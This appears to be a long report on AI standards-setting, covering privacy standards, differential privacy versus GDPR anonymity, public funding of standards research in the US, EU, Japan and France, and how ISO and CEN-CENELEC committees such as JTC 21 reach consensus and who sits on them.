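ISO/IEC 27091 is the one most directly about machine learning. It is being written by SC 27, the joint subcommittee on security and privacy, not by SC 42. National bodies commented on the draft until February 25, 2026, according to DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 27091* (2025), and the final text entered the formal approval stage on July 13. ISO27001security's commentary, *ISO/IEC 27091*, lists attacks covered by the draft, such as working out whether someone's data was used to train a model or extracting training data from it. The suggested defences include limiting access, anonymising data and filtering a model's inputs and outputs. The document offers guidance, not requirements, so an organisation could not fail an audit against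 it for choosing an epsilon of 10.

Companies can obtain a certificate for ISO/IEC 27701. The previous edition was an extension to a security management system, but DNV's *Updated version of ISO/IEC 27701 standard released* says that a company can now adopt the privacy standard on its own. CEN and CENELEC adopted the new edition in the month it was released. Like ISO/IEC 42001, the standard applies to the organisation, so two certified clinics could publish the same statistic, one with an epsilon of 0.1 and the other with an epsilon of 10.

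A European draft standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 17926*, would refine ISO/IEC 27701 so that certifiers could also assess individual processing operations. For the clinic, that might mean its monthly publication. The draft went out for public enquiry in May 2026, and the final standard is planned for publication in July 2027.

### Private in mathematics, anonymous in law

EU data protection law uses a different test. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not apply to anonymous information. Under its recital 26, information is anonymous if no means that someone is reasonably likely to use would identify the person, given the cost, the time and the available technology. The legal test therefore depends on realistic attackers and circumstances, whereas differential privacy is a property of the procedure that produced the result and holds whatever the attacker knows.

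A publication can meet the mathematical definition of privacy without meeting the legal one. Suppose the clinic publishes the name of every resident of its town with a number beside it. The number is 1 for patients and 0 for everyone else, plus Laplace noise at an epsilon of 10. Adding or removing a patient changes only one number, by one before the noise is added, so the list is differentially private. But a reader who assumed that every number above 0.5 meant "patient" would be right about 99.7% of the time. A regulator would be very unlikely to accept that list as anonymous.

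A statistic can also count as anonymous without satisfying differential privacy. The exact number of people treated for addiction in France last year would almost certainly count as anonymous, since no realistic reader could use it to identify anyone. But it fails differential privacy at every epsilon, because removing any one patient from the data changes the probability of publishing that total from one to zero.

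A proof of differential privacy with a small epsilon that covers all of a person's data would still be strong evidence that a result is anonymous. The GDPR would continue to apply to the clinic, because its original records remain personal data.

### Easier than fairness, up to a point

Shaham and colleagues contrast privacy, which has accepted metrics, with fairness, which has many definitions that often conflict. Privacy also has competing definitions, and Near and Darais list five variants of differential privacy. But an analyst can convert the other four into the version with ε and δ, whereas nobody can convert equality of opportunity into predictive parity. If two products protect the same unit with the same δ, the one with the lower ε has the stronger guarantee. It may be impossible to rank two hiring programs by fairness in this way, because each can be fairer than the other on a different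 metric.

So a committee on fairness has to decide both what to measure and how much is acceptable, while a committee on differential privacy mostly has only the second decision left, which is still a value judgement. The clinic can calculate that reducing epsilon from 1 to 0.1 increases the likely error from 3 patients to 30. Whether the extra privacy justifies the larger error depends on how badly exposure would hurt a patient and what health planners would do with a more accurate figure.

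A standard could set a default epsilon for one kind of use and require organisations to justify exceeding it. Microsoft appears to have done something similar internally, with an epsilon of 4 for each user's data over six months of private machine learning. A less ambitious standard could require every organisation to publish its epsilon, delta, unit, time period and running total. Auditors could check these without first agreeing on how much privacy people deserve.

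### Consent and purpose

Privacy also includes more than what results reveal. Shaham and colleagues define information privacy as people's right to some control over how others collect and use their data. Epsilon doesn't measure that control. Suppose the clinic sells its patients' records to an insurer, which uses them to train a model at an epsilon of 0.1. The model reveals almost nothing about any one patient, but the patients never agreed to the sale or the training, and the insurer now has their records.

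The model could also harm people who were never in the data. If it shows that former addiction patients make more claims, the insurer could raise premiums for all of them. Near and Darais state that differential privacy does not prevent inferences about a person that someone could make without that person's data. In comments on the NIST draft, the World Privacy Forum (2024) objected to the idea that people "contribute" their data, because companies routinely buy, sell and trade personal information and put it to new uses.

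Withdrawing consent is another problem. ISO27001security criticises the draft of ISO/IEC 27091 for not adequately addressing what happens when people whose data trained a model ask a company to delete it. With a low epsilon, the model would be almost the same without any one person's data, which might be an argument against retraining it. The company would still have to deal with the original record. To check this, an auditor would need evidence of what each person agreed to and what the company did with their data. A management standard such as ISO/IEC 27701 is better suited to producing that evidence than a limit on epsilon.

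## What does public research funding do for standards?

Public money pays for some of the research behind standards and for some of the people who draft them. It has helped trade unions and consumer groups take part in European committees, and in Japan it paid for a guideline that became a source for an ISO/IEC report. There is much less evidence that this funding changes what standards require or how soon they appear.

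Public funders can pay for the underlying science, bring scattered researchers together, build tests, run projects meant to feed into a standards committee's draft, or pay people to attend meetings. Their effect on standards is easiest to trace when the money goes to activities closely tied to a committee.

### Fairness research in the United States

The National Science Foundation (NSF), a US agency that funds university research, ran a programme on fairness in AI with Amazon. Each planned to provide about $10 million over three years (Nextgov, *How NSF and Amazon Are Collectively Tackling Artificial Intelligence-Based Bias*, 2021). The call for the third round offered $7.6 million for 10 to 12 projects of up to three years, at $600,000 to $1 million each (NSF, 2021). NSF chose 13 projects in 2022 (Amazon Science), and ExecutiveGov put the awards at up to $9.5 million. NSF's public list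 of awards understates the full cost because it leaves out Amazon's share (NSF, *Notice for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon*).

Amazon sells AI systems, so its money could have influenced research into whether such systems are fair. NSF kept the company out of the selection of projects. People who worked for Amazon could take part only if their main job was elsewhere and they acted in that capacity. But these rules did not cover the programme's purpose, which the partners shared and which included AI systems that are "readily accepted". A project to make a hiring program fairer suited that purpose better than one on whether employers should stop using such programs, which might also have failed the call's requirement for "computational innovation".

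The call named proofs that fairness criteria are mutually inconsistent as an example of suitable work, and this inconsistency is what stops committees from settling on one metric. It also stated that choosing a metric is more than a technical question and needs the views of policymakers, managers and product developers. The research had to be transformative, work in real systems and come with a strong evaluation plan, but it did not have to contribute to a standard. Any effect on a standard would therefore come later, through committee members who had read the resulting papers. One way to look for this effect is to search the reference lists of documents such as TS 12791 for work from the programme.

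NSF has since archived the programme. It had run for its planned three years, so its closure is not a sign of political pressure. That pressure came in April 2025, when NSF announced it was ending grants that did not fit its priorities, including those on diversity, equity and inclusion and on misinformation. In June a federal judge ordered the agency to restore grants to researchers at the University of California, but the order did not cover researchers at other universities.

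Projects chosen in 2022 lasted three years at most, so few would have lost much time by ending early. The larger effect may be on research that nobody now proposes. A careful applicant might avoid studying whether a program rejects too many qualified women, because that could look like a study of diversity.

### Networks in Europe

The European Union also pays researchers to work together. CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, lists 90 participants in one such network, AI4EU. A later call offered around €4 million for a project to connect universities, companies and public bodies that work on AI, data and robotics. CORDIS lists that call as *European coordination, awareness, standardisation & adoption of trustworthy European AI*, so the project's work was to include standardisation.

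The French research organisation CEA is an example of how a network could influence a standard. According to *No Trust without regulation!* (2023), its programme on trustworthy AI led to workshops with safety engineers and to involvement in TAILOR, a European research network. CEA also works on Adra-e, an EU project that monitors AI standards and makes recommendations about them, and takes part in ISO and CEN-CENELEC committees. Its staff could therefore take an idea from a research workshop to a drafting group without waiting for a committee member to read a paper.

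A list of memberships does not show that any idea has moved from research into a standard, and the number of participants is a poor guide to whether they agreed on anything. It would be more useful to know whether groups that had used different words for the same thing began to use the same one, or whether fairness and privacy researchers who met through a network went on to write papers together. A funder could check for both fairly easily in published work.

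### A test bed and a guideline in Japan

Auditors can't check a requirement until someone has developed a test for it. In Germany, the research institute Fraunhofer IAIS has worked with DIN and the Federal Office for Information Security on test procedures for AI systems, according to CEA-List's *Confiance.ai Day* (2024). In Japan, a single project produced a testing tool, a guideline and a contribution to an international document.

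The funding agency NEDO spent ¥13.85 billion from 2020 to 2024 on AI meant to improve alongside the people who use it, according to its presentation to its evaluators, *人と共に進化する次世代人工知能に関する技術開発事業* (2025). One of about 20 projects in the programme dealt with the quality of machine learning systems. AIST, a national research institute, ran that project until the end of fiscal 2023. The guideline therefore cost far less than the programme's total.

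NEDO planned for a standard from the start. It separated results that participants should patent to compete from results they should publish so that as many people as possible would use them. It put methods for evaluating AI in the second category and planned a standards proposal for fiscal 2023.

AIST published the first edition of its *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline* in June 2020 and the fourth in December 2023. AIST (2022) explains the reasoning behind it in a set of slides. Developers first analyse the problem and design a dataset to suit it, then check that the data they collect match the design. Next, they check that the model is accurate and stable, that the software around it is reliable, and that quality does not decline once people are using the system. AIST also built a test bed, Qunomon, which includes the project's techniques for measuring quality.

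Meanwhile, SC 42 was writing a technical report on AI and functional safety, ISO/IEC TR 5469. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on equipment working correctly, such as an automatic brake engaging in time. In September 2022, AIST told NIST in its *Comments on the second draft of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2022) that the current draft of the technical report included "some of our results". ISO and IEC had published the report by February 2024, according to NEDO's *2024年度実施方針*, its plan for fiscal 2024. NEDO now says the report reflects much of the guideline.

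The claims of "some" and "much" differ, and both come from organisations with an interest in the project's success. Still, this is the clearest link between a grant and a committee text among the cases here. The guideline came first, AIST reported the contribution while the draft was still in progress, and anyone with both documents can compare them.

The link does not extend to requirements on fairness, transparency or privacy, because TR 5469 is only a technical report and its subject is safety. In November 2025 ETUC listed a technical specification on the same subject, ISO/IEC TS 22440, among SC 42's projects. Its first part will contain requirements, and comparing them with the guideline would show whether any of AIST's work has become a requirement an auditor could check.

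The guideline has remained in use since the grant ended. NEDO reports that more than 100 company engineers have studied it in courses, and that about 50 members have joined a group that promotes AI quality management. AIST continued the work with its own resources and published a version for generative AI in May 2025. The *Data quality management guidebook* (2026) from Japan's AI Safety Institute has an appendix on the guideline's fourth edition.

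NEDO's *プロジェクト・制度評価分科会の評価結果について* reports that an outside panel praised both the guideline and its use in international standards. The programme as a whole was also meant to help raise Japan's labour productivity by at least 20% by 2030, but the panel found no clear causal link between the programme's results and that goal.

### Two budgets in France

France paid one group to develop technology and another to develop standards, as part of a national programme to make AI systems secure, reliable and certifiable. Confiance.ai, a group of companies and research institutes, worked on the technology. It started in January 2021 with €45 million over four years, according to *Confiance.ai* in the trade publication ActuIA. AFNOR, the French national standards body, worked on the standards. ActuIA reports that the government committed €1.2 million to that part, so Confiance.ai's budget was almost 40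 times as large.

CEA-List reported that by March 2024 Confiance.ai had about 50 partners, 120 published documents and more than 60 software components. Renault used Confiance.ai's methods to evaluate an AI system that inspects welds on vehicle frames, because quality managers had been reluctant to rely on the system for critical welds. The industrial gas company Air Liquide improved a program that counts bottles in rain, in snow and at night. CEA-List also says Confiance.ai is active in recommending standards for the risks covered by the AI Act, but does not name a draft standard that Confiance.ai changed.

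The link between AFNOR's much smaller budget and standards is easier to see. In the summer of 2021, AFNOR consulted 260 French organisations and people working on AI, then published a roadmap that listed transparency, explainability and fairness among the qualities to standardise. *Plateforme de normalisation de l'IA* (2024), a report from the French AI industry association Hub France IA, describes French-led European work on the characteristics of trustworthy AI and on a catalogue of risks. The work on characteristics appears to be the trustworthiness framework that now includes the draft on logging.

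Confiance.ai's main purpose was to help French industry use AI in critical products, so the €45 million was not necessarily wasted. AFNOR's experts may also have relied on its research, since CEA belonged to Confiance.ai and took part in the committees. Still, the comparison suggests that a government can gain a leading role in drafting a standard for a small fraction of what it spends on research. A funder that wants its research included in a standard should probably set aside money for drafting.

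### Paying people to attend

Drafting a European standard takes years of meetings. Large companies can send staff because they have a commercial interest in the result, but people affected by the standard, such as rejected job applicants, have no employer to pay for them to attend. The EU therefore funds organisations that represent consumers, workers, environmental groups and small businesses.

The European Commission gave details of this funding in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The first three organisations in the table receive operating grants, which support their running costs. Small Business Standards receives action grants, which pay for specific activities. The sums are for all their standards work, of which AI is only a part.

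| Organisation | Whom it represents | EU grants, yearly average | Role in JTC 21, the European AI committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
| ECOS | Environmental groups | €833,000 | Follows the work but is less active |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | Leads the task group on inclusiveness |
| Small Business Standards | Small businesses | €1.65 million | Leads the working group on risk and quality management |

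These organisations have gained positions of some influence, but the size of each one's grant does not predict how active it is on AI. ECOS receives more than twice as much as ETUC but does less in this committee, presumably because most of its work is on other standards. The figures therefore can't be used to estimate how much it costs to be represented in AI standards work.

The Commission's June 2025 evaluation of European standardisation found that EU funding mostly covers these organisations' costs, but that they still struggle with how long the work takes, what it costs and how standards bodies govern themselves. They also see uneven participation at national level as a handicap. More money could pay for more meetings, but it would not give these organisations more power under the committees' rules.

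Civil society groups also have sources of support other than EU grants. ANEC held a webinar in October 2025 to introduce a checklist for judging whether AI standards protect fundamental rights, and thanked the European AI & Society Fund for supporting it. ANEC's *Ongoing and past projects* advises other civil society groups to try national ministries, private foundations and an EU programme called StandICT.

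StandICT has awarded fellowships worth over €7 million in total to more than 900 individual experts working on standards for information and communication technology, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The average is a little under €8,000 per person, enough for some travel and a few weeks' work but not for a salary.

Fellows take part in drafting. In StandICT.eu's *Provide comments on WD prEN AI Trustworthiness Framework* (2024), one fellow reports contributing to a draft that went to national experts in November 2024. Another has worked on risk management and cybersecurity, according to StandICT.eu's *Expert contribution on Artificial Intelligence at CEN/CENELEC JTC21*. StandICT.eu's page on prEN 18283, *AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems*, lists Patrick Bezombes as an involved fellow with the role of convenor. He has also chaired the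 French committee on AI standards, according to ActuIA.

The listing shows that the fellowship programme has supported someone with a leading role in the European bias standard. It does not show which clauses he wrote, or whether he would have done the same work without a fellowship.

The Commission also gives grants directly to CEN and CENELEC. These can pay for secretariat support, work on particular standards, or outside experts where a committee lacks technical knowledge or is not inclusive enough. Several grants have gone to standards for the AI Act.

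### Why researchers might stay away

Scientists who join a drafting group give up time they could have spent on papers, which universities reward. The European Commission describes rules under which CEN and CENELEC acquire the rights to exploit experts' contributions and working documents should not leave the bodies involved. Experts may keep using their own contributions as long as this doesn't harm the joint work, but they can't publish successive drafts to show a promotion panel what they changed. An €8,000 fellowship compensates them for some of their time, but not for the lack of a publication.

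Standards work can also seem remote from a researcher's interests. Someone who studies when two fairness metrics conflict may spend a meeting discussing whether to use "shall" or "should" in a clause. The choice matters a great deal to an auditor but is unlikely to lead to a new research result.

Some direct evidence comes from France, though it concerns AI companies and their customers more than academics. From October 2022 to April 2023, AFNOR and Hub France IA held nine online sessions on AI standards and regulation, including the opening meeting. Total attendance was 251, counting repeat attendees each time. The smallest session drew 10 people, and the one on ethics in AI standards drew 19. The organisers concluded that organisations using AI knew nothing about standards. Suppliers knew more, but worried about the cost of buying and implementing standards, which they thought small firms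 could hardly afford.

People who choose to attend a session on standards are probably more interested in them than most, so French industry as a whole may have known even less. But most of the discussion took place before the European Parliament settled its position on the AI Act, when companies had less reason to prepare.

If a lack of money keeps researchers away, larger fellowships should help. If a lack of credit does, universities could count a published standard towards promotion, and standards bodies could let experts describe their contributions once the text is final. Both changes would cost very little.

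### Does public money widen the agenda or narrow it?

The best argument for public funding is that nobody else has much reason to pay. Everyone who applies for a job would benefit a little from a good test for bias, but no single applicant would benefit enough to fund one. The same is true of shared datasets and common terms. Without public money, companies would probably develop many of the tests, starting with those that matter to their customers.

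Public funders also have preferences. NSF required the lead researcher on each fairness project to have expertise in computer science, which made it harder for a sociologist or lawyer to set the research question. It also suggested that proposals centred on differential privacy would fit better in its cybersecurity programme. That division was sensible, but a team studying how privacy protection harms small groups would have had to decide whether to emphasise fairness or privacy.

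The founding members of France's Confiance.ai included makers of aircraft, cars and military equipment. CEA-List describes tests on welds, bottles and objects in aerial photographs. These are useful tests of reliability, but they don't measure whether a system treats groups of people fairly. Both the Japanese and the French programmes did more for safety and reliability than for fairness, perhaps because industrial partners could agree on how to judge reliability, such as what counts as a bad weld.

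Long programmes also have trouble keeping up with the technology. Confiance.ai began almost two years before ChatGPT appeared. Morvan (2024) reports in *Towards the engineering of trustworthy AI applications* that the programme did not address generative AI, though some of its results apply there. NEDO let its researchers change their plans when language models improved, which is one reason AIST could publish a guideline for generative AI in 2025.

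National governments often want influence in return for their money. Hub France IA states that the French programme aimed partly to promote standards that serve French interests. AFNOR's *Stratégie française de normalisation 2025-2030* (2026) presents standards as part of industrial policy and a source of national sovereignty. A government-funded expert may be independent of Google, but not necessarily of that government's industrial plans. This is less of a problem in an international committee than it would be if one government wrote the standard alone, because experts from other countries can object.

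Grants also tend to go to people and organizations that are already established. NEDO gave its quality project to a national institute, and StandICT's fellows include the chair of a national committee. Experience helps in drafting, and a newcomer might need a year to learn the procedures. But if funders choose only experienced people, the committees will continue to lack the groups that are not represented now.

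Political change is harder to guard against. When NSF changed its priorities in 2025, researchers could lose their only grant for reasons unrelated to the quality of their work. Company funding has the same weakness, since a firm can close a research team whenever it likes. A field with several funders in several countries would be safer than one that depends on NSF or on companies.

Funders could widen the agenda by paying for work that a draft standard needs but no research community has taken on. For example, the common fairness datasets do not record religion. A funder could pay for one that does, built with data from consenting volunteers, and for tests that use it. Providers could then use the dataset and tests when they consider religious bias under the European bias standard.

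### Has anyone measured the effect?

The evaluations described here count participants, documents and costs, or rely on people involved in a project to say what it achieved. None of them isolates the effect of funding on the content of a standard or how quickly it was developed.

Comparing how far standards have progressed can mislead about the effect of public funding. EN 18286, on quality management, was the first AI Act standard that the EU cited. It came from a working group led by Small Business Standards, which receives public funding. The bias standard also has a convenor with public support, but it is still a draft. The difference may have more to do with the subject, because companies have used quality management standards for decades but have never agreed on a measure of fairness.

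Timing is an equally unreliable guide to the effect of funding. The AI Act standards were late despite the EU's grants, and the European Commission told the Ombudsman that it was concerned about the delay. According to ETUC, the technical board of CEN and CENELEC introduced exceptional measures in October 2025 to speed up the work, including small drafting groups for six of the most delayed texts. If a draft moved faster after that, the new measures, the grants and approaching legal deadlines could all have contributed.

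StandICT could provide a better test. If it ranks applicants for its fellowships, those who narrowly won one should be similar to those who narrowly missed out. A researcher could compare how many meetings each group attended over the next two years, how many comments they submitted and how many of those comments changed the text of a standard. A clear gap would be good evidence that the money made a difference. The comments are in working documents that CEN and CENELEC keep confidential, so the study would need their cooperation.

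## How does a committee agree on a text, and who takes part?

At ISO, IEC, CEN and CENELEC, experts write the standards, and national standards bodies vote on whether to approve them on behalf of their countries. Each national body also sends experts to the working groups and gathers comments at home. An expert from a bank, a university or a trade union can therefore work on a text for two years without having a vote on it.

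The committees aim for consensus, which means general agreement without sustained opposition on important points from any important group with an interest in the standard. Consensus does not require unanimity. In practice, whether a committee reaches it depends largely on whose opposition the chair considers important and how long the objectors can keep objecting.

### From proposal to publication

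ISO/IEC 24970, a standard on logging by AI systems, is an example of the usual route. The ISO/IEC Directives, the rule book that the two organisations share, set out these stages:

| Stage | What happens | What it takes to pass | Fixed period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | A national body or committee proposes a project | Two-thirds of the participating countries that vote, and usually five that promise to work on it | Usually 12 weeks |
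| Working draft | A group of experts writes the text | The group considers it ready | None |
| Committee draft | National bodies comment | Consensus or, in case of doubt, two-thirds of the participating countries that vote | 8 to 16 weeks |
| Enquiry draft | All national bodies vote and comment | Two-thirds of the participating countries that vote, and no more than a quarter of all votes against | 8 weeks for translation, then 12 for voting |
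| Final draft | All national bodies vote yes or no | The same as for the enquiry draft | 8 weeks |

"Participating" countries commit to working on the committee's projects and voting on them, while other countries only observe. The fixed periods in the process add up to at least 48 weeks. ISO says a standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication, so experts spend most of that time writing the text and dealing with comments.

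ISO registered the enquiry draft of the logging standard on September 17, 2025, and scheduled a three-month ballot to start on November 18, according to ETUC. The two months in between were for translation. The transparency taxonomy, ISO/IEC 12792, was ready for publication that autumn, but administrative problems rather than disagreement delayed it.

The limit on votes against is often the harder condition to meet. Suppose 30 participating countries vote on an enquiry draft and no other country does. Twenty votes in favour would meet the two-thirds requirement, but the ten votes against, a third of the total, would exceed the limit and the draft would fail. It can pass with at most seven votes against. Abstentions and votes against submitted without a technical reason aren't counted.

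National bodies submit their comments on a form that identifies the clause, labels the comment as general, technical or editorial, and proposes new wording. The working group accepts, modifies or rejects each proposal and records its decision. This can take many meetings. By November 2025, the European group on risk management had dealt with requests to reconsider its decisions on two clauses and was still working through requests on a third.

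If the comments on an enquiry draft lead to technical changes, the countries vote again on the revised text. They can only approve or reject it as written, and the committee keeps any further technical objections for the next edition.

CEN and CENELEC have a similar process with fewer formal stages. When a working group has finished its draft, a public enquiry opens for about 12 weeks, and anyone can comment through their national standards body. The group revises the text, and the members then have eight weeks for a yes-or-no Formal Vote. At least 55% of the members voting must be in favour, and their countries must contain at least 65% of the population of all the countries voting. Germany's vote therefore carries much more weight than Malta's. (Abstentions don't count here either.)

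At IEEE, people or companies vote instead of countries. A balloting group forms for each standard, and its members declare what kind of interest they represent, so that no single interest dominates. At least 75% of the group must return a ballot, and 75% of those voting yes or no must approve. Members see the unresolved objections and the replies to them, and can change their votes. A company or a consumer organisation can take part without first persuading a national delegation, provided it can spare someone to do the work.

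### How "shall" becomes "should"

Most of the bargaining is over single words. Suppose a European working group is drafting a standard for hiring programs, and its first draft contains this invented clause:

"The provider shall report the true positive rate for each group at risk of discrimination."

"Shall" makes it a requirement to report this rate, the share of qualified people whom the program selects. One country's delegation objects that small software firms have no data on applicants' ethnicity, and that collecting it could break data protection law. It asks for "should", which would make reporting a recommendation. Several delegations prefer the original, but the draft is already late and they need this country's support on other clauses. They settle on:

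"The provider should report, where feasible, the true positive rate for each group at risk of discrimination."

The group has consensus because nobody objects any longer. Suppose a provider finds that its program selects 80% of the qualified men and 60% of the qualified women, but publishes only its overall accuracy. An auditor would find that the provider fails to conform to the first version of the text but conforms to the second. A competitor that publishes a smaller gap of ten points might even lose customers to this provider.

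The objection was reasonable, but the group could have addressed it without dropping the requirement. It could have written, for example, that the provider "shall report the rate for each group on which it lawfully holds data, and shall state which groups it could not test and why". An auditor could check that, and a small firm could comply with it. Who attends matters partly because somebody has to think of such wording and defend it over several meetings.

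European standards that support a law face some pressure to be precise. Before citing a standard in the Official Journal, the European Commission checks whether the text is clear enough to rule out arbitrary choices and whether its tests are reproducible. A clause with "should" and "where feasible" would do badly on both checks. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the AI Act drafts against the same checklist, and one of the main problems was the level of detail in the technical requirements.

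### Why committees are slow

The best-known research on delay concerns the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. In *Standard Setting Committees* (2012), the economist Timothy Simcoe examined why its work slowed down between 1993 and 2003. The technology grew more complex in those years, but companies also had more to gain or lose from each standard as the internet became commercial.

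To separate the two explanations, Simcoe compared IETF documents meant to become standards with those that only provide information, which participants have less reason to fight over. Simcoe estimated how much money was at stake from the share of messages on a group's mailing list that came from commercial participants. Standards took longer where that share was higher, but informational documents did not. Simcoe concluded that the slowdown could be linked to conflict over who would benefit.

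This evidence is good, but it is not experimental. Companies may have joined the groups with the hardest subjects, and the comparison with informational documents only partly rules that out. IETF members were arguing about technology, while an AI committee also has to deal with disputes about values.

Progress in JTC 21 is consistent with Simcoe's explanation. On October 14, 2025, its working group on operational aspects agreed unanimously on a text about quality management, while another group did not expect to have a working draft on bias, a more disputed subject, until December. But bias is also a newer subject for standards bodies, so it might have taken longer even without a conflict.

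Delay may help a committee choose a better standard. In *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (2012), Joseph Farrell and Simcoe modelled standard-setting as a waiting game in which each side has its own proposal and hopes the other will give in first. The side with the better proposal has more reason to hold out, so waiting tends to select good standards, though slowly. In the model, letting a neutral party break the deadlock can work better than either waiting or choosing at random.

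The model leaves out compromises like the one on "should", which AI committees routinely make. In a real committee, the side that holds out longest may simply be the one that can pay its experts to keep attending.

### The shortcut of October 2025

By autumn 2025 the standards for the AI Act were badly late, and the Act's rules on high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC, which oversee all their standards work, intervened twice. On September 30 they postponed any new JTC 21 project that the Commission had not requested for the AI Act. Working groups had to finish dealing with the enquiry comments on the requested standards before starting anything else.

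The boards met again on October 14–16 and adopted two more drastic measures:

- A small drafting group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The regular working groups would then receive them "for information and final comments" before the public enquiry.
- If the vote at the end of the enquiry was positive, CEN and CENELEC could publish the standard directly, without a Formal Vote.

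CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* calls the measures exceptional and temporary, and says they are meant to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

Skipping the Formal Vote saves the eight weeks of voting and the time the working group would have spent revising the text beforehand. The working group leaves any comments from the enquiry for the next version, which JTC 21 is supposed to start preparing immediately after publication. ISO also allows a committee to skip its final vote, but only when it makes no technical changes after the enquiry. Under the European measure, CEN and CENELEC could publish the text unchanged even if a comment revealed a technical mistake. A country that noticed the mistake would have to vote against the whole standard or accept the mistake until the next version.

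CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025), a law firm's briefing, reports that several committee members objected, warning that the measures could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. Some of the drafters thought the faster process was likely to do serious harm to standardisation. The six drafts covered some of the most disputed subjects, including the trustworthiness of high-risk systems, their datasets and bias. In response to the objections, the chair of JTC 21 worked with the group leaders on a plan to carry out the decision while taking the concerns into account.

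There was also a good case for haste. Without standards, each provider would have to work out for itself what the Act's general wording requires, which is hardest for small firms with no legal department. A flawed standard that JTC 21 corrects a year or two later might be more useful to them than a better one that arrives after the deadline. The public enquiry would stay open to everyone, and the Commission would still review each text before citing it. At JTC 21's Copenhagen meeting that November, the Commission stressed how urgently it needed the overdue standards, according to CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*.

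The deadline then became less certain. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that on November 19 the Commission proposed linking the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of harmonised standards and other support. An amendment to the Act, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), followed in July. If the rules wait for the standards, companies are less likely to face duties before there are standards explaining how to meet them. But the people the rules protect also have to wait, so a slow committee can harm them even if it eventually writes a better text.

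The small drafting group seems the less worrying of the two measures. A few people usually write the first version of any text, and the working groups could still comment on this one. Publishing without acting on the enquiry comments is a bigger loss, especially for the bias standard. Many of the people with the most at stake in that standard, such as job applicants, have no seat on the committee, and the enquiry is their main chance to influence the text.

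The standards on bias and logging will both miss the target of late 2026 despite the measures, though they might have been even later without them. The EU cited the quality management standard in October 2026, but that was not due to the new drafting group, because the working group had agreed on the draft on the first day of the boards' meeting.

In October 2026 the Commission proposed changes to EU law that would cut the average time to develop a European standard, on AI or any other subject, from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). The changes would set clearer deadlines and let companies use interim results to support a claim of conformity. If Simcoe's explanation also holds for AI, a deadline may lead the parties to settle for a vaguer text, because it will not make them agree.

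### Who is on the committee?

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, says that companies dominate JTC 21, but the Commission cites a survey that seems to show the opposite.

CEN and CENELEC do not publish experts' employers, so Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO) identified as many committee members as it could and classified them by employer. Its January 2025 report, *Bias baked in*, covers 143 people, 55% of whom worked for companies or consultancies. The sample included 23 academics (16%) and 13 civil society representatives (9%), according to *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*, an article on the findings. The members CEO could identify may not be typical of the whole committee.

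The Commission's figure comes from a March 2025 questionnaire in which JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness asked experts about their nationality, gender and the interests they represented. The Commission told the European Ombudsman that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. It did not give the response rate or explain who counted as independent. The full results are on the committee's closed platform, and the Commission says it has no official statistics of its own.

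Both figures could be accurate, partly because they may describe different people. An expert from a consumer group probably has more reason to answer a questionnaire about inclusiveness than an engineer from a large software company. If so, the survey would overstate the share of experts who don't represent business.

Consultants could account for the rest of the difference. CEO counts them with business, but a self-employed consultant filling in the questionnaire might well choose "independent", and the Commission's summary has no separate category for consultants. Reclassifying eight consultants in CEO's sample as independent would reduce the business share to just under half.

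Neither label suits every consultant. One may work for an AI company that does not appear on any list, another may have no client on the committee but hope to sell advice on complying with the standard, and a third may simply be interested in the subject. CEO has asked for consultants to declare their interests and name the clients they represent, which would let readers judge for themselves.

A headcount is only a rough guide to influence, because someone whose employer pays them to work on standards full time can prepare more comments than a volunteer who joins one call a month. The small drafting group may have reinforced this advantage, since its members had to be "already active". However, EU grants have helped societal organisations gain some leading roles, and groups such as 5Rights, which campaigns for children, and Algorithm Audit also take part.

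Both figures also leave out the national committees that decide how each country votes. If half of JTC 21's experts came from civil society but companies held most of the seats on the largest countries' national committees, civil society could strongly influence the draft and still lose the vote. European organisations such as ANEC and ETUC have no vote of their own, and neither does the Commission, although seven of its officials were registered as observers.

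The Commission also defends a large role for industry because companies have technical knowledge that the committee needs and will be the main users of the standards. These are reasons to include companies, but they don't settle how many seats companies should have or whether the public should know which companies take part.

### Closed papers and a complaint

Outsiders cannot check either side's figures, because JTC 21 works largely in private. Its working documents are confidential, and a code of conduct forbids participants to reveal other participants' identities or employers when using information from outside the official minutes. The European Commission explained in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that the membership list and minutes were on a closed platform for data protection and copyright reasons. Outsiders who want to read them can apply to join the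 committee through a national standards body.

The IETF is much more open than JTC 21. Simcoe could study the IETF's delays because it makes its drafts and mailing lists public, but nobody outside JTC 21 could do the same study of that committee.

On July 16, 2025, CEO complained to the European Ombudsman (case 1974/2025/MIK). It argued that harmonised standards form part of EU law, as the EU's highest court has held, and that the public should therefore be able to see how they are made. CEO wanted the Commission to apply rules like those for its own expert groups, which would include publishing experts' employers, minutes and working documents, and ensuring a better balance of interests.

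The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry that September. In the opening letter, Anjinho (2025) put a list of questions to the Commission about its role in monitoring the standards, and asked to inspect documents. The Commission's defence, which it sent in February 2026, rested on several arguments:

- CEN and CENELEC are private organisations. The Commission can request standards, monitor the work and refuse to cite a poor result, but it cannot dictate the technical content or the organisations' internal rules.
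- A draft has no legal effect until the EU cites the finished standard, so the court's ruling on public access does not cover drafts or minutes. Releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards through their members.
- Members of expert groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest. That rule would exclude AI providers and the expertise they bring.
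- Anyone can comment during the public enquiry. After citation, EU countries and the European Parliament can formally object to a standard.

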